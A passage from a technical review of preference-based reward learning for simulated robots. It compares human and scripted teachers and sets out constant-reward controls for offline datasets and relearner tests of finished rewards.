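Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tested three kinds of reward network with both human and simulated teachers. The first scores each step separately, as in the 2017 design. The second has a memory of earlier steps. The third, their own, also learns how much each step should count. The agents learned offline, from recorded behaviour, without controlling the robot during training. Most of the recordings came from D4RL, a standard collection. The researchers labelled pairs of clips themselves, giving 100 or 500 labels for each set of Hopper or Walker2D recordings and up to 1,000 for an ant in a maze. A simulated teacher then labelled the same pairs using the oracle reward.

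The scores in the table are averages of eight runs per dataset. For the robot arm, they are success rates. For the other tasks, a score of 0 matches random movement and 100 matches an expert.

| Tasks | Teacher | Step by step | With memory | Preference Transformer | Trained on the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2D | People | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| | Program | 80 | 86 | 80 | |
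| Ant in a maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| | Program | 26 | 39 | 50 | |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |
| | Program | 77 | 73 | 78 | |

On Hopper and Walker2D, the two older designs scored about 15 to 17 points higher when the program gave the labels than when people did. An experimenter who had used only the program would have chosen the network with memory, which scored 13 points below the new design when people gave the labels. Kim and colleagues also found that people and the program disagreed quite often on every task. They conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading and that the field needs new benchmarks.

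The result looks less general when the datasets are considered separately. The older designs scored lower with human teachers than with simulated ones only on Hopper, and on Walker2D they scored about two points higher. The winner also changes only because of one set of Hopper recordings, where the standard deviation between runs ranged from 24 to 38 points. Without that set, the new network wins with both teachers. All eight runs used the same human labels, so the variation between them doesn't measure how much labellers differ.

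In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward network. They compared it with agents trained on Preference Transformer's learned reward by two offline algorithms, IQL and CQL. For Hopper and Walker2D they reused the human labels from Kim and colleagues, and they labelled 600 pairs of HalfCheetah clips themselves. With human labels, the direct method averaged 79 over six datasets, IQL 68 and CQL 62. When a program gave the labels instead, the direct method and IQL did about as well as before, but CQL's score dropped sharply. IQL and CQL used the same kind of learned reward, so the labels alone can't explain the drop. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat human and simulated teachers as interchangeable.

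Yuan, Hao and colleagues (*Uni-RLHF*, 2024) hired about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The researchers showed them five examples with expert explanations and discarded labels from anyone who did badly on pairs that experts had already judged. On a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The table gives average scores over nine sets of Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah recordings, with three runs each.

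| Training algorithm | Reward network | Crowd | Program | Trained on the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Step by step | 73 | 74 | 82 |
| | Transformer | 69 | 70 | |
| CQL | Step by step | 50 | 51 | 78 |
| | Transformer | 56 | 52 | |
| TD3+BC | Step by step | 52 | 75 | 76 |
| | Transformer | 72 | 63 | |

With TD3+BC, the simpler network scores about 12 points higher than the transformer when both learn from the program's labels, and 20 points lower when both learn from the crowd's. With IQL, the two kinds of label give similar average scores, but the results on individual sets of recordings can differ widely. On one set of Hopper recordings, IQL with the transformer scored 68 with the crowd's labels and 37 with the program's. On another, it scored 23 with the crowd's and 64 with the program's. The similar averages could also mean that IQL depends little on the reward when it learns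 from these recordings. A control with a constant reward would test this.

### Why people disagree with the oracle

Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Kim and colleagues told labellers to mark down a hopper that landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further, and a walker that slipped or used only one leg. The oracle is the default reward, which has no term for steadiness or for using both legs, so a careful labeller has to contradict it. In one pair of maze clips, the program ranked an ant lying on its back above an upright one because it was closer to the goal, while the person preferred the upright ant. Low agreement can therefore reflect a difference in goals rather than mistakes by the person.

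People can also judge only what they see, and they cannot see torque, even though the instructions asked for low energy use. This matters little for Hopper, where the default torque penalty is at most 0.003 per step. Small differences in speed matter more, because the program picks a winner however close the totals are. In the first round of the walker experiment, the crowd expressed a weak preference or none on most pairs.

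A third possibility is that people respond to the course of a clip as a whole. In the Bradley-Terry formula every step counts equally, but a person may remember a stumble better than the fifty uneventful steps around it. Preference Transformer allows for this by giving each step a weight $w_t$:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t}{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t+\exp\sum_t w^2_t\,\hat r^2_t}$$

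The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the entire clip. If all weights are 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the formula reduces to the usual one.

In clips of the ant, the learned weights rose sharply when it turned towards the goal or flipped over. With 300 human labels, the network also trained Hopper to flip twice in one jump, which requires a reward that keeps count of rotations. The step-by-step network failed to do this. The extra flexibility is therefore useful, but these results are only indirect evidence about how people judge. Preference Transformer also did better than the older designs in the mazes when the program gave the labels. The program adds up the steps equally, so part of the gain must come from the network itself.

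### Judging a clip by where it is heading

People may also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares judging clips by *partial return* with judging them by *regret*. Partial return is the sum of rewards within the clip, as in the usual formula. Regret is the total reward the robot gave up during the clip by not acting in the best possible way. Lindner and colleagues measured the regret of whole policies, while here the same idea applies to a short clip.

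Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward that any policy could still collect from state $s$. If the physics has no randomness, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t+V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

A clip in which the robot does everything right has a regret of 0. The predicted choices again follow a logistic curve, with the lower regret favoured:

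$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

The 2 m/s goal gives a simple case where the two disagree. Suppose the cheetah can change its speed by at most 0.5 metres per second at each step. From a standstill, the best it can do is move at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and then 2 metres per second, so $V^*=-2-1.5-1-0.5=-5$. Starting from 1 metre per second, $V^*$ is −1.5, and from 1.5 it is −0.5.

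| Clip | Speeds (m/s) | Speed after the clip | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −5 − (−4.5 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Staying too slow | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 − (−3 − 1.5) = 3 |

A teacher who judges by partial return has a 0.82 probability of preferring the cheetah that stays too slow, while one who judges by regret has a 0.95 probability of preferring the cheetah that is speeding up. The clip of the cheetah speeding up has the lower partial return only because it began from a standstill.

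The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a grid world, not MuJoCo. Fifty people gave 1,812 preferences between clips of a delivery van, after learning the dollar value of each outcome, such as $50 for a delivery and −$50 for hitting a sheep, and driving the van themselves. The average loss in predicting their choices was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.54 for partial return, 0.57 for regret and 0.50 for guessing. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual choices well.

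The van experiment rules out different goals as an explanation for the disagreement, because its participants knew the oracle's values. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, they tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

If people judge by regret but the network is trained as if they added up rewards, it will learn the wrong quantity. In the example, staying at 1 metre per second adds 1 point of regret per step and speeding up adds none. A network trained on such preferences will tend towards a reward of −1 for staying at that speed and 0 for speeding up from it, whereas the oracle gives −1 in both cases. The network's values approximate the *optimal advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens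 when the optimal advantage is used as a reward. An agent that maximises the exact optimal advantage can still behave perfectly, because only optimal actions give the maximum total of 0. Its oracle return would then be excellent, even though the learned reward differed greatly from the oracle reward.

Regret-based labels also carry information that is missing when an error-free teacher compares sums of reward. Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of winning 11 points or losing 10, and the safe choice earns 0. The teacher ranks a win above the safe choice and the safe choice above a loss. The ranking would be the same if a win were worth only 9, which would make gambling a mistake, so it doesn't show whether to gamble. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited regret-based labels always reveal the optimal behaviour, whereas labels based on partial return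 sometimes don't.

But $V^*$ assumes that the robot will act perfectly once the clip ends, and viewers may not expect this. Someone who thinks the cheetah will overshoot might prefer the clip where it stays slow. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect people's preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores ways to get people to judge clips the way the algorithm assumes they do.

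An experimenter with an oracle reward could also program a simulated teacher to judge by regret, using the comparison agent's estimates of future reward in place of $V^*$. Testing a method with both this teacher and the usual one would show how much the method depends on the assumption that people add up rewards.

### Why researchers still use simulated teachers

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out that user studies are costly and complex. At three to five seconds each, the 280,000 judgements in the walker experiment would take between 230 and 390 hours, and they were used to test one method on three tasks with one robot. A new method that trains its own robot will produce new clips, so other researchers can't simply reuse the labels to test it, but a program can label the new clips by exactly the same rule.

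Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used both simulated and human teachers. Their method, SDP, labels 50,000 steps of random movement with the lowest possible reward and trains the reward network on them before asking the teacher anything, so the network starts out assigning low reward to aimless movement. They added SDP to four existing methods and tested each with and without it on nine tasks, with five runs per condition. SDP significantly improved 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task and never significantly worsened one.

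The experiments with a simulated teacher took 360 runs. In the user study, a session of 60 to 90 minutes produced two runs, one with PEBBLE and one with SDP added. At that rate, replacing the simulated teacher with people would have taken 180 sessions. A simulated teacher also lets the experimenter vary one kind of error at a time, as B-Pref does. For example, it can be made short-sighted but otherwise perfect, which a person can't be on request.

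Muslimani and Taylor call simulated teachers efficient and controlled but argue that tests with real people are essential. They surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on people other than their own authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts.

Sixteen people acted as teachers in a separate study. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, with 40 comparisons per run, and twelve taught a cart to do the same with a pole, with 48. Three did both. On each task, SDP significantly beat PEBBLE in either final score or performance over all of training. On the cart task, SDP did about as well with people as with the simulated teacher.

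The experimenters also report no significant difference between participants with different backgrounds, but the groups were too small to rule one out. On the pendulum task, SDP's average final score was 642 for participants with a computer science background and 328 for the others, whose average had a margin of error of 408 points. The tasks were also very easy, because the experimenters chose ones that an agent can learn from few labels.

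Metcalf and colleagues accept simulated labels for developing a method and testing its parts, but warn that the final results may not carry over to people. A researcher could therefore compare many designs with a simulated teacher and then test a few with people. Those few should include some that lost in simulation, because the ranking can change. In the TD3+BC experiments, the step-by-step network won with the simulated teacher but scored 52 with labels from the crowd, while the transformer scored 72.

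## Offline tasks where a constant reward does as well as the true one

In many of the experiments with human teachers, the agents learned offline from a fixed set of recordings. Each recorded step holds a state, an action, the next state and a reward, so an experimenter can hide the oracle reward by replacing the recorded rewards with learned ones.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether the deleted rewards had mattered. As a constant-reward control, they replaced every reward in 17 D4RL datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained agents on them. A constant reward contains no information about the goal, so if an agent trained on it does as well as one trained on the true reward, scores on that dataset can't distinguish a good learned reward from a useless one.

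The MuJoCo datasets in D4RL differ in how well trained the recorded agent was. "Random" datasets record an untrained policy, "medium" ones a partly trained agent, and "expert" ones a fully trained agent. "Medium-replay" records an agent's training up to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert recordings. The table shows some of the returns for AWR (advantage-weighted regression), one of the four training algorithms that Shin and colleagues tried. Each number is an average of three runs.

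| Dataset | True reward | Random policy | Zero everywhere | Average reward everywhere | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | −286 | 3,898 | 3,984 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | −286 | 493 | 511 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 18 | 964 | 1,193 | 0% |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 86.3% |

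The last column measures how much an agent loses without the true reward. Write $G$ for the return with the true reward, $A$ with the average reward, $Z$ with zeros, and $U$ for the random policy, which needs no training. Then

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max\big(G-\max(A,Z,U),\,0\big)}{G-\min(A,Z,U)}\times100\%$$

On HalfCheetah's random recordings, the true reward scores 11.0, the best alternative −48.3, and the worst −285.8, so the degradation is $(11.0+48.3)/(11.0+285.8)$, or 20%. On the medium recordings, a constant reward lowers the cheetah's score by only 112 points out of 4,096 and slightly raises the hopper's.

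Shin and colleagues kept five datasets for their main experiments: two mazes, a traffic simulation, a robot kitchen and HalfCheetah-random. Their rule was to keep datasets with a degradation of more than 20%, though HalfCheetah-random comes to 19.98% before rounding. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, set the cut-off at 25%.

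The cheetah is also a weak choice because even the agent trained on the true reward hardly moved, with a return of 11 over 1,000 steps. It probably beat the agent trained on zeros by wasting less torque, so a learned reward that matches that agent's return on these recordings hasn't taught the cheetah to run.

### What a good score on these datasets is worth

Shin and colleagues trained reward networks on comparisons from a simulated teacher, using five ways of choosing which pairs to compare. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the agent trained on the true reward scores 100. The constant rewards can be scored on the same scale.

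| Dataset | Better of the two constant rewards | Learned rewards, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 61 to 94 |
| Medium-sized maze | −11 | 44 to 86 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80 | 84 to 114 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 97 | 94 to 103 |
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 89 to 94 |

On the medium hopper recordings, all five learned rewards did worse than a constant reward. Their scores, around 92% of the true reward's, would look like a success without that baseline. In the mazes, a constant reward was nearly useless, and the best learned rewards achieved most of the true reward's performance with 10 to 15 comparisons.

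A fairer score would start from the constant-reward agent instead of the random policy:

$$\frac{\text{learned}-\text{constant}}{\text{true}-\text{constant}}$$

On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, the denominator would be only 112 points, and chance differences between three runs could easily be larger than that. The formula would then give erratic values, as it should, because the dataset leaves almost no room for a difference between rewards to show.

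A dataset can be usable for testing rewards with one training algorithm but not with another. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay recordings, AWR scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,935 with a constant, so the dataset looks useless for testing rewards. But CQL, another offline algorithm, scored 5,603 with the true reward and 1,145 with a constant. In the medium-sized maze, AWR's score depended heavily on the reward, but a third algorithm, BEAR, scored 19 with the true reward and 30 with a constant. Experimenters therefore have to run the constant-reward control with the algorithm they will use for the final training.

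A method can also have a degradation of zero either because it does well with both rewards or because it fails with both. With HalfCheetah's expert recordings, BEAR did well, scoring 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with a constant, while AWR failed, scoring about 500 with each.

The percentages aren't comparable across algorithms, because Shin and colleagues divided by the size of $G$ alone for every algorithm except AWR. On HalfCheetah's random recordings, BEAR scored 0.8 with the true reward and −0.5 with a reward of zero. They report this gap of about one point as a 160% degradation, but the formula they used for AWR would give less than 0.5%.

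### When training amounts to copying

The simplest explanation applies to expert recordings. AWR trains the policy $\pi$ to make the recorded actions likely, but gives more weight to actions that turned out well:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the recording, $V(s)$ is AWR's estimate of the return from state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference between them affects the weight. An action gets a weight of 2.7 if its return was $\beta$ above the estimate and 0.37 if it was $\beta$ below.

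If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are both zero and every weight is 1. The policy then learns to copy the recorded behaviour, which is called behavioural cloning. If the recordings are of an expert, a policy that copies them well also performs at an expert level.

A nonzero constant has the same effect as zero if all recordings are equally long. If some end early, a positive constant gives more weight to the longer ones, and the episode endings reveal part of the goal. This probably explains why AWR scored 130 with the average reward but 29 with zeros on Hopper's random recordings. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, and the two constants gave similar results there.

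Copying can't explain an agent that ends up much better than its recordings, and this also happens.

### The survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. They tried setting every reward to zero, replacing rewards with random numbers between 0 and 1, and reversing the sign of the true reward. The table shows results for ATAC, one of their five algorithms, on D4RL's scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Each result for a trained agent averages ten runs.

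| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

On the medium hopper recordings, the agents trained on the three wrong rewards all did about twice as well as the recorded behaviour, and better than the agent trained on the true reward.

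Li and colleagues attribute this to how offline algorithms handle missing data. An offline agent can't test actions that are missing from the recordings, so it may greatly overestimate their results. Many algorithms are therefore *pessimistic*, meaning they assume that anything outside the recordings is bad. This leads the agent to stay within the recorded situations for as long as it can, whatever the reward, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

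For example, suppose that every recorded reward is zero and that the algorithm assigns −1 to each step in an unrecorded state, with a discount factor of 0.99. The hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so every state after a fall is unrecorded. A hopper that never falls gets a return of 0, one that falls after 50 steps gets about −60, and one that falls after 500 steps gets about −0.7. The agent therefore learns to stay up, even though the recorded rewards include no penalty for falling.

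The episode lengths fit this account. The medium hopper recordings last 457 steps on average, and agents that copied them stayed up for 541. ATAC agents trained on the reversed reward stayed up for 998 of the 1,000 possible steps, even though that reward penalised every step they survived.

The hopper has to move forward as well as stay up, and it does so because the recordings show little else. In most of the Hopper and Walker datasets, longer recordings also have higher returns, so an agent that tries to stay up as long as possible will usually score well. The medium-replay recordings are more varied and include poor ways of staying up as well as good ones. Agents trained on them with the wrong rewards still did better than copying, but fell far short of those trained with the true reward.

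HalfCheetah lacks this advantage because its recordings all last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't favour the better ones. With wrong rewards, ATAC did about as well as copying on the medium recordings but clearly worse on the medium-expert ones, where a cheetah can stay within the data by running slowly.

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about this, which needs three conditions. The recordings must cover what the best policy does, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have a *positive bias*. A positive bias means that any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible by the wrong reward is also nearly optimal by the true one. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ then comes close to the best policy $\pi^*$:

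$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\hat\pi}\le O(\iota)$$

$V_r$ is the expected return under the true reward, and the error $\iota$ shrinks towards zero as the dataset and the pessimism grow. The trained policy is also unlikely to leave the region the data covers.

The theorem relies mostly on the positive bias in the data, which an experimenter can't check without knowing the true reward. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are instead biased against what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

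### Training on wrong rewards as a control

Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates an offline algorithm should train it on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They made this recommendation for testing algorithms, but it applies equally to testing learned rewards. They also propose a score for how strongly a dataset is biased:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\}}$$

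$J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on the wrong rewards. If we set $J^*$ to the expert's 100, the medium hopper recordings score 12 and the medium cheetah recordings score 1.7.

The gap between scores with the true reward and with a constant is a better guide than the bias score to whether a dataset is a good test of learned rewards. The medium cheetah recordings have a low bias score, but ATAC scored only 51 on them with the true reward and 43 with a reward of zero. Even a perfect learned reward would therefore improve on the constant by just eight points.

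In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, agents trained with IQL scored about the same with labels from a crowd as with labels from a program, possibly because IQL hardly uses the reward on these recordings. Li and colleagues also tested IQL. On the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert HalfCheetah datasets, it averaged 63 with the true reward and 44 with every reward set to zero, so the reward clearly matters there.

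The answer is less clear for Hopper and Walker. On the six datasets of the same grades, IQL averaged 79 with the true reward and 51 with zeros. But Li and colleagues removed the steps on which the robot falls before they trained on wrong rewards, and IQL averaged only 32.5 when they removed those steps and kept the true reward. The missing steps could explain the whole drop. ATAC did about as well without these steps as with them on the medium Hopper recordings, so its result there doesn't have this problem.

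The way Li and colleagues chose settings also makes the wrong rewards look a little better than they should. For each dataset and reward, they tried up to four combinations of settings and kept the one with the best true score, so even the agents with no information about the goal got some help from the oracle. An experimenter who runs the control should fix the settings beforehand or choose them in the same way for the learned reward.

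The problem also occurs in robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues recorded 15 such tasks from Meta-World, ending each episode when the arm succeeded. In a peg-insertion task, agents that copied the recordings succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time when trained with the true reward, 88% with an all-zero reward and 92% with the reversed reward. Li and colleagues note that without the early endings, recordings from these tasks would generally have no such bias, because successes and failures would be equally long.

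### Goals that the recordings don't show

A new goal can remove the bias, because recordings that favour the old goal may be poor examples of the new one. For example, an AWR cheetah agent trained on the medium recordings with a constant reward earns almost 4 points per step under the default reward, so it must run at 4 m/s or slightly more. Under an oracle that rewards running at 2 m/s, it would lose at least 2 points per step, which is no better than standing still. The medium-replay recordings should suit this goal best, since they presumably include both slow and fast running. The experimenter would only have to recalculate the rewards.

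Shin and colleagues wrote several new goals for this reason. In the medium maze, the agent is a ball pushed by forces. They marked a region in the middle that the ball should avoid on its way to the target. After 25 comparisons, the agent took a longer route around that region.

They also used an open maze without inner walls, where the recordings show the ball moving between random points. From these recordings, they trained the agent to move the ball in circles in either direction, to trace a "Z" or a digital "2", and to keep the ball near the top. No recording contains a full circle, so the agent had to join pieces of different recordings. One of the researchers gave the preferences for the counter-clockwise circles.

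For CartPole, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of random control. Each episode ran for 200 steps, so the pole could swing all the way round and the endings provided no information about the task. The researchers then taught three behaviours and counted how many of the 200 steps showed each one.

| Behaviour | Steps in the recordings | Steps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
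| Windmilling clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Windmilling counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The balancing result is convincing, because a pole under random control rarely stays within 24 degrees of upright. The windmilling counts are harder to interpret, because a step counts as clockwise windmilling if the pole is turning clockwise and the cart is in view. A pole that only swung back and forth, with the cart always in view, would therefore score about 100 in each direction. Compared with that baseline, 190 is a strong result and 128 is a modest one. The count also doesn't measure speed, although the goal was to swing the pole as fast as possible.

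In a pilot study, six people each compared 100 pairs of clips from the medium-sized maze, where the goal was D4RL's own target. Shin and colleagues pooled the labels and trained a reward on 15 of them, which they chose by how much several reward networks disagreed. The resulting agent scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Choosing the 15 labels at random gave nearly the same score, 122.5.

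This is the strongest evidence in the study that people can teach a reward offline, because there is a control for the same maze. An agent trained on a constant reward scored at most 34.5. By the fairer formula above, the human labels recovered 88% of what the true reward adds. The participants also taught the ball to circle the open maze, and all six appear to have succeeded, judging from pictures of the paths.

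| Goal | Is it new? | How the experimenters scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching D4RL's target in the medium-sized maze (pilot) | No | Oracle return |
| Reaching the target without entering the forbidden region | Yes | By eye |
| Circles, shapes and staying at the top of the open maze | Yes | By eye |
| Balancing and windmilling in CartPole | Yes | By counting steps |

None of the new goals has an oracle return, and the only oracle score belongs to a goal that came with the dataset. The forbidden region would have been easy to score, for instance by subtracting a penalty for each step inside it. Shin and colleagues also did not report results for constant-reward agents on the new goals. For CartPole, the recordings are a fair substitute for such an agent, at least with an algorithm like AWR, because an agent trained on zeros would copy the random control. In the open maze, an agent that copied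 the recordings would wander between random points and would be unlikely to trace a circle.

### The earlier warning in DERAIL

Shin and colleagues credit *DERAIL*, by Freire and colleagues, with the observation that hiding the rewards of a standard benchmark isn't enough, because a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often sufficient to imitate the original agent. But Freire and colleagues warn only about tasks whose episodes can end early, and their evidence comes from the two tiny tasks described earlier, not from MuJoCo robots. They credit the example to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

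They accidentally ran a version of the control when they tested the 2017 comparison method on those two tasks, where every step earns the same reward. All clips had the same length, so every pair was a tie and the reward network kept the random values it started with. Even so, while some of the 15 runs did no better than random, others matched the expert, and any one of those alone would have looked like successful reward learning.

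Freire and colleagues responded with small diagnostic tasks that each test one ability. One task separates learning a goal from copying behaviour. The expert goes right twice and earns 2 points. The learner starts after a first step to the left, where going left earns a point and going right loses one, so an agent that copies the expert loses a point. The 2017 method was the only one they tested that succeeded, because it compares clips of the learner's own behaviour. On D4RL's expert recordings, copying the expert would earn a nearly perfect score.

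### Do researchers now run the control?

For every offline task, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also reports the scores of an agent trained on the true reward and an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere. On most of the tasks, agents trained on learned rewards score between these two. Like Shin and colleagues, the paper makes this comparison because the reward has little effect on what offline algorithms learn from expert recordings.

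Another way to deal with the problem is to choose suitable data. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets from which agents can't learn the task with random or constant rewards, and cites the survival instinct as the reason for this choice. The locomotion tasks in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where episodes normally all have the same length, so a recording's length doesn't indicate how good it is. An agent might still score well by copying the recordings, and checking this requires a constant-reward run on them.

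D4RL's locomotion recordings are also still used. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses four of these datasets and compares its agents with three other preference methods and an agent trained on the true reward. It also reports how closely the learned rewards correlate with the true ones, a measure that doesn't depend on how the offline algorithm uses them. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the crowd and program labels from Yuan and colleagues and compares its learned rewards with those of other networks and with the oracle. These comparisons can show that one learned reward beats another, but not how much of either score an agent trained on a constant reward would have reached. Testing that takes one extra training run per dataset and random seed, and no labels.

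## Training a new agent on the finished reward

In most online experiments since 2017, the scored agent is the *sampler*, which produced the clips for the teacher and trained while the reward was still changing. A high oracle return for the sampler shows that the whole process worked, but it is weak evidence about the finished reward, because the sampler never had to learn the task from that reward.

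Each version of the reward only had to improve the sampler from where it stood at the time. Suppose the 2 m/s cheetah has overshot to 3 metres per second and slowed down again after new labels corrected the reward. The final version might look like this:

| Speed (m/s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle reward | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Final learned reward | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

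The sampler is already at 2 metres per second, where any change of speed lowers the learned reward, so it stays there and scores perfectly. A new cheetah starts at rest, and its reward falls from −0.8 to −1.2 when it begins to move. It may therefore never learn to run, even though the learned reward is highest at exactly the right speed. If the network gave +0.3 for standing still, even perfect training would leave the new cheetah at rest, yet the sampler's score could be the same.

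The experimenter can test the finished reward by freezing it, training a new agent (the *relearner*) on it from scratch, and scoring that agent with the oracle.

### More training for the sampler, worse results for the relearner

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on HalfCheetah with its default goal. They included the robot's position in its observations, so the reward network received all the inputs needed to compute the oracle reward. A simulated teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds, choosing its answers at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. They varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward, using the same algorithm and settings as the sampler.

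Samplers that trained for longer earned higher oracle returns, but new agents trained on their rewards performed worse. An experimenter who scored only the sampler would have chosen the longest training, which produced the worst rewards for training a new agent.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the mix of clips. They plotted the clips from one run of 8 million steps and one of 1 million. Nearly all the clips from the longer run had a high oracle reward, while those from the shorter run were spread across good and bad behaviour. The amount of training between rounds could explain this difference. Both samplers received about 40 comparisons per round, but the sampler in the longer run trained for 160,000 steps between rounds and the other for 20,000. The longer-trained sampler can learn to run well within a few rounds, so few of its labels describe a cheetah that is still learning.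 The reward network would then fit fast running closely but give poor guidance to an agent that can't run yet.

Christiano and colleagues had the reverse problem when they collected all the labels at the start. They normally asked more questions early on, which probably covered early behaviour better than a constant schedule does.

The coverage explanation is still a hypothesis. A direct test would keep the 8-million-step sampler but replace a few hundred of its late comparisons with comparisons of early clips. If the explanation is right, the relearners should recover.

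Training five relearners on each reward is useful because reinforcement learning sometimes fails by chance. If only one of the five fails, the cause is probably that training run, but if all five fail, the cause is probably the reward.

The reversal did not appear in a gridworld where an agent has to walk from one corner of a 10-by-10 room to another. Training the sampler for longer did not noticeably hurt the relearners there, and they did slightly better than their samplers. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a simple world either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little and fails completely, which would rule out a gradual decline.

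### Averaging five rewards

A second gridworld, with 400 cells, shows a different failure. A wall with a narrow gap divides it into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed inside, so the teacher saw few clips from outside, and the network's predictions for the outside cells were largely arbitrary.

With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. In 20 runs with the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so this difference could not be seen in their scores.

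Suppose the best inside cell has a learned reward of 10, and the predictions for the 200 outside cells have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent, the highest outside prediction will typically be about 11, and a relearner that finds that cell will leave the inside room for it. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 and the highest outside prediction to about 5, so the best inside cell typically has the highest learned reward again. Real networks make correlated errors, so averaging them will usually help less than averaging independent ones.

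In this gridworld, the experimenters computed the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so the policy reflects the reward in every cell, including those a sampler would rarely reach. On HalfCheetah they used a single reward network, so it is unknown whether averaging would have prevented the reversal there. They also caution that their tasks and oracle rewards are simple, and that averaging and shorter sampler training may not fix relearning failures on a larger scale.

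### Loopholes that the teacher had been closing

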